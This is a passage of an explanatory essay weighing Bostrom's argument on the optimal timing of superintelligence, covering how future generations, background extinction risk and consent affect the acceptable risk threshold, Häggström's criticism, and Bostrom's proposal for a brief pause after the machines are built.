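Doubt about the benefits lowers the threshold, because less is lost by waiting. Slow drug trials hardly change it, because even if cures take ten years to reach patients after a launch, a year's delay still postpones them by a year. Counting years of life instead of lives lowers the threshold if the people who die in a given year are mostly old and would gain few extra years. But if superintelligence made everyone young again, as Bostrom supposes, an 80-year-old would lose as much by dying as a 20-year-old, and the threshold would return to 0.73.

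Counting future generations makes by far the largest difference to the answer. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom quotes Bostrom's 2013 estimate that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. On that estimate, even such a tiny cut would justify a year's delay, which would lose 60 million lives. In 2026 Bostrom deliberately considers only people now alive.

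Even someone who cares mainly about future people should not wait forever to build superintelligence, because something else could end humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of superintelligence against other dangers that it might remove. Suppose that engineered diseases and nuclear war together have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and that a safe superintelligence would end that danger. To be worthwhile, a year's delay would then have to cut the risk from AI by roughly 0.1 percentage points. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people who value their own survival would gamble more.

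#### Who decides

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds Bostrom's approach reckless because many people care about their grandchildren's world or humanity's survival, and would not trade a large chance of everyone's death for a very long life. Bostrom does consider love for relatives, but expects it to roughly cancel out, since the young also want their parents to live. Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, which a patient gives before surgery. Häggström would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

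Replying to similar criticism under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view, all things considered, though it may be part of a better one. He adds that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to work out the odds. That is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but unlike a patient offered surgery, nobody can opt out of a launch of superintelligence.

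Bostrom also warns that a pause can backfire. One that comes too early may make people unwilling to pause when it would help. It may move the work to less careful countries or to the armed forces, or become a permanent ban. He therefore suggests going quickly until the machines exist and then pausing briefly before using them widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers could study the real system during the pause instead of guessing at it. In his illustrative figures, the first three and a half months of such a pause cut the risk by 30%, and the following year cuts it by another quarter.

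He prefers a pause in which the leading company gives up some of its lead, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But early in 2026 he judged that any such lead was only a few months. The leading company could therefore carry out the first part of his pause alone, but its rivals would also have to stop for the year after that.
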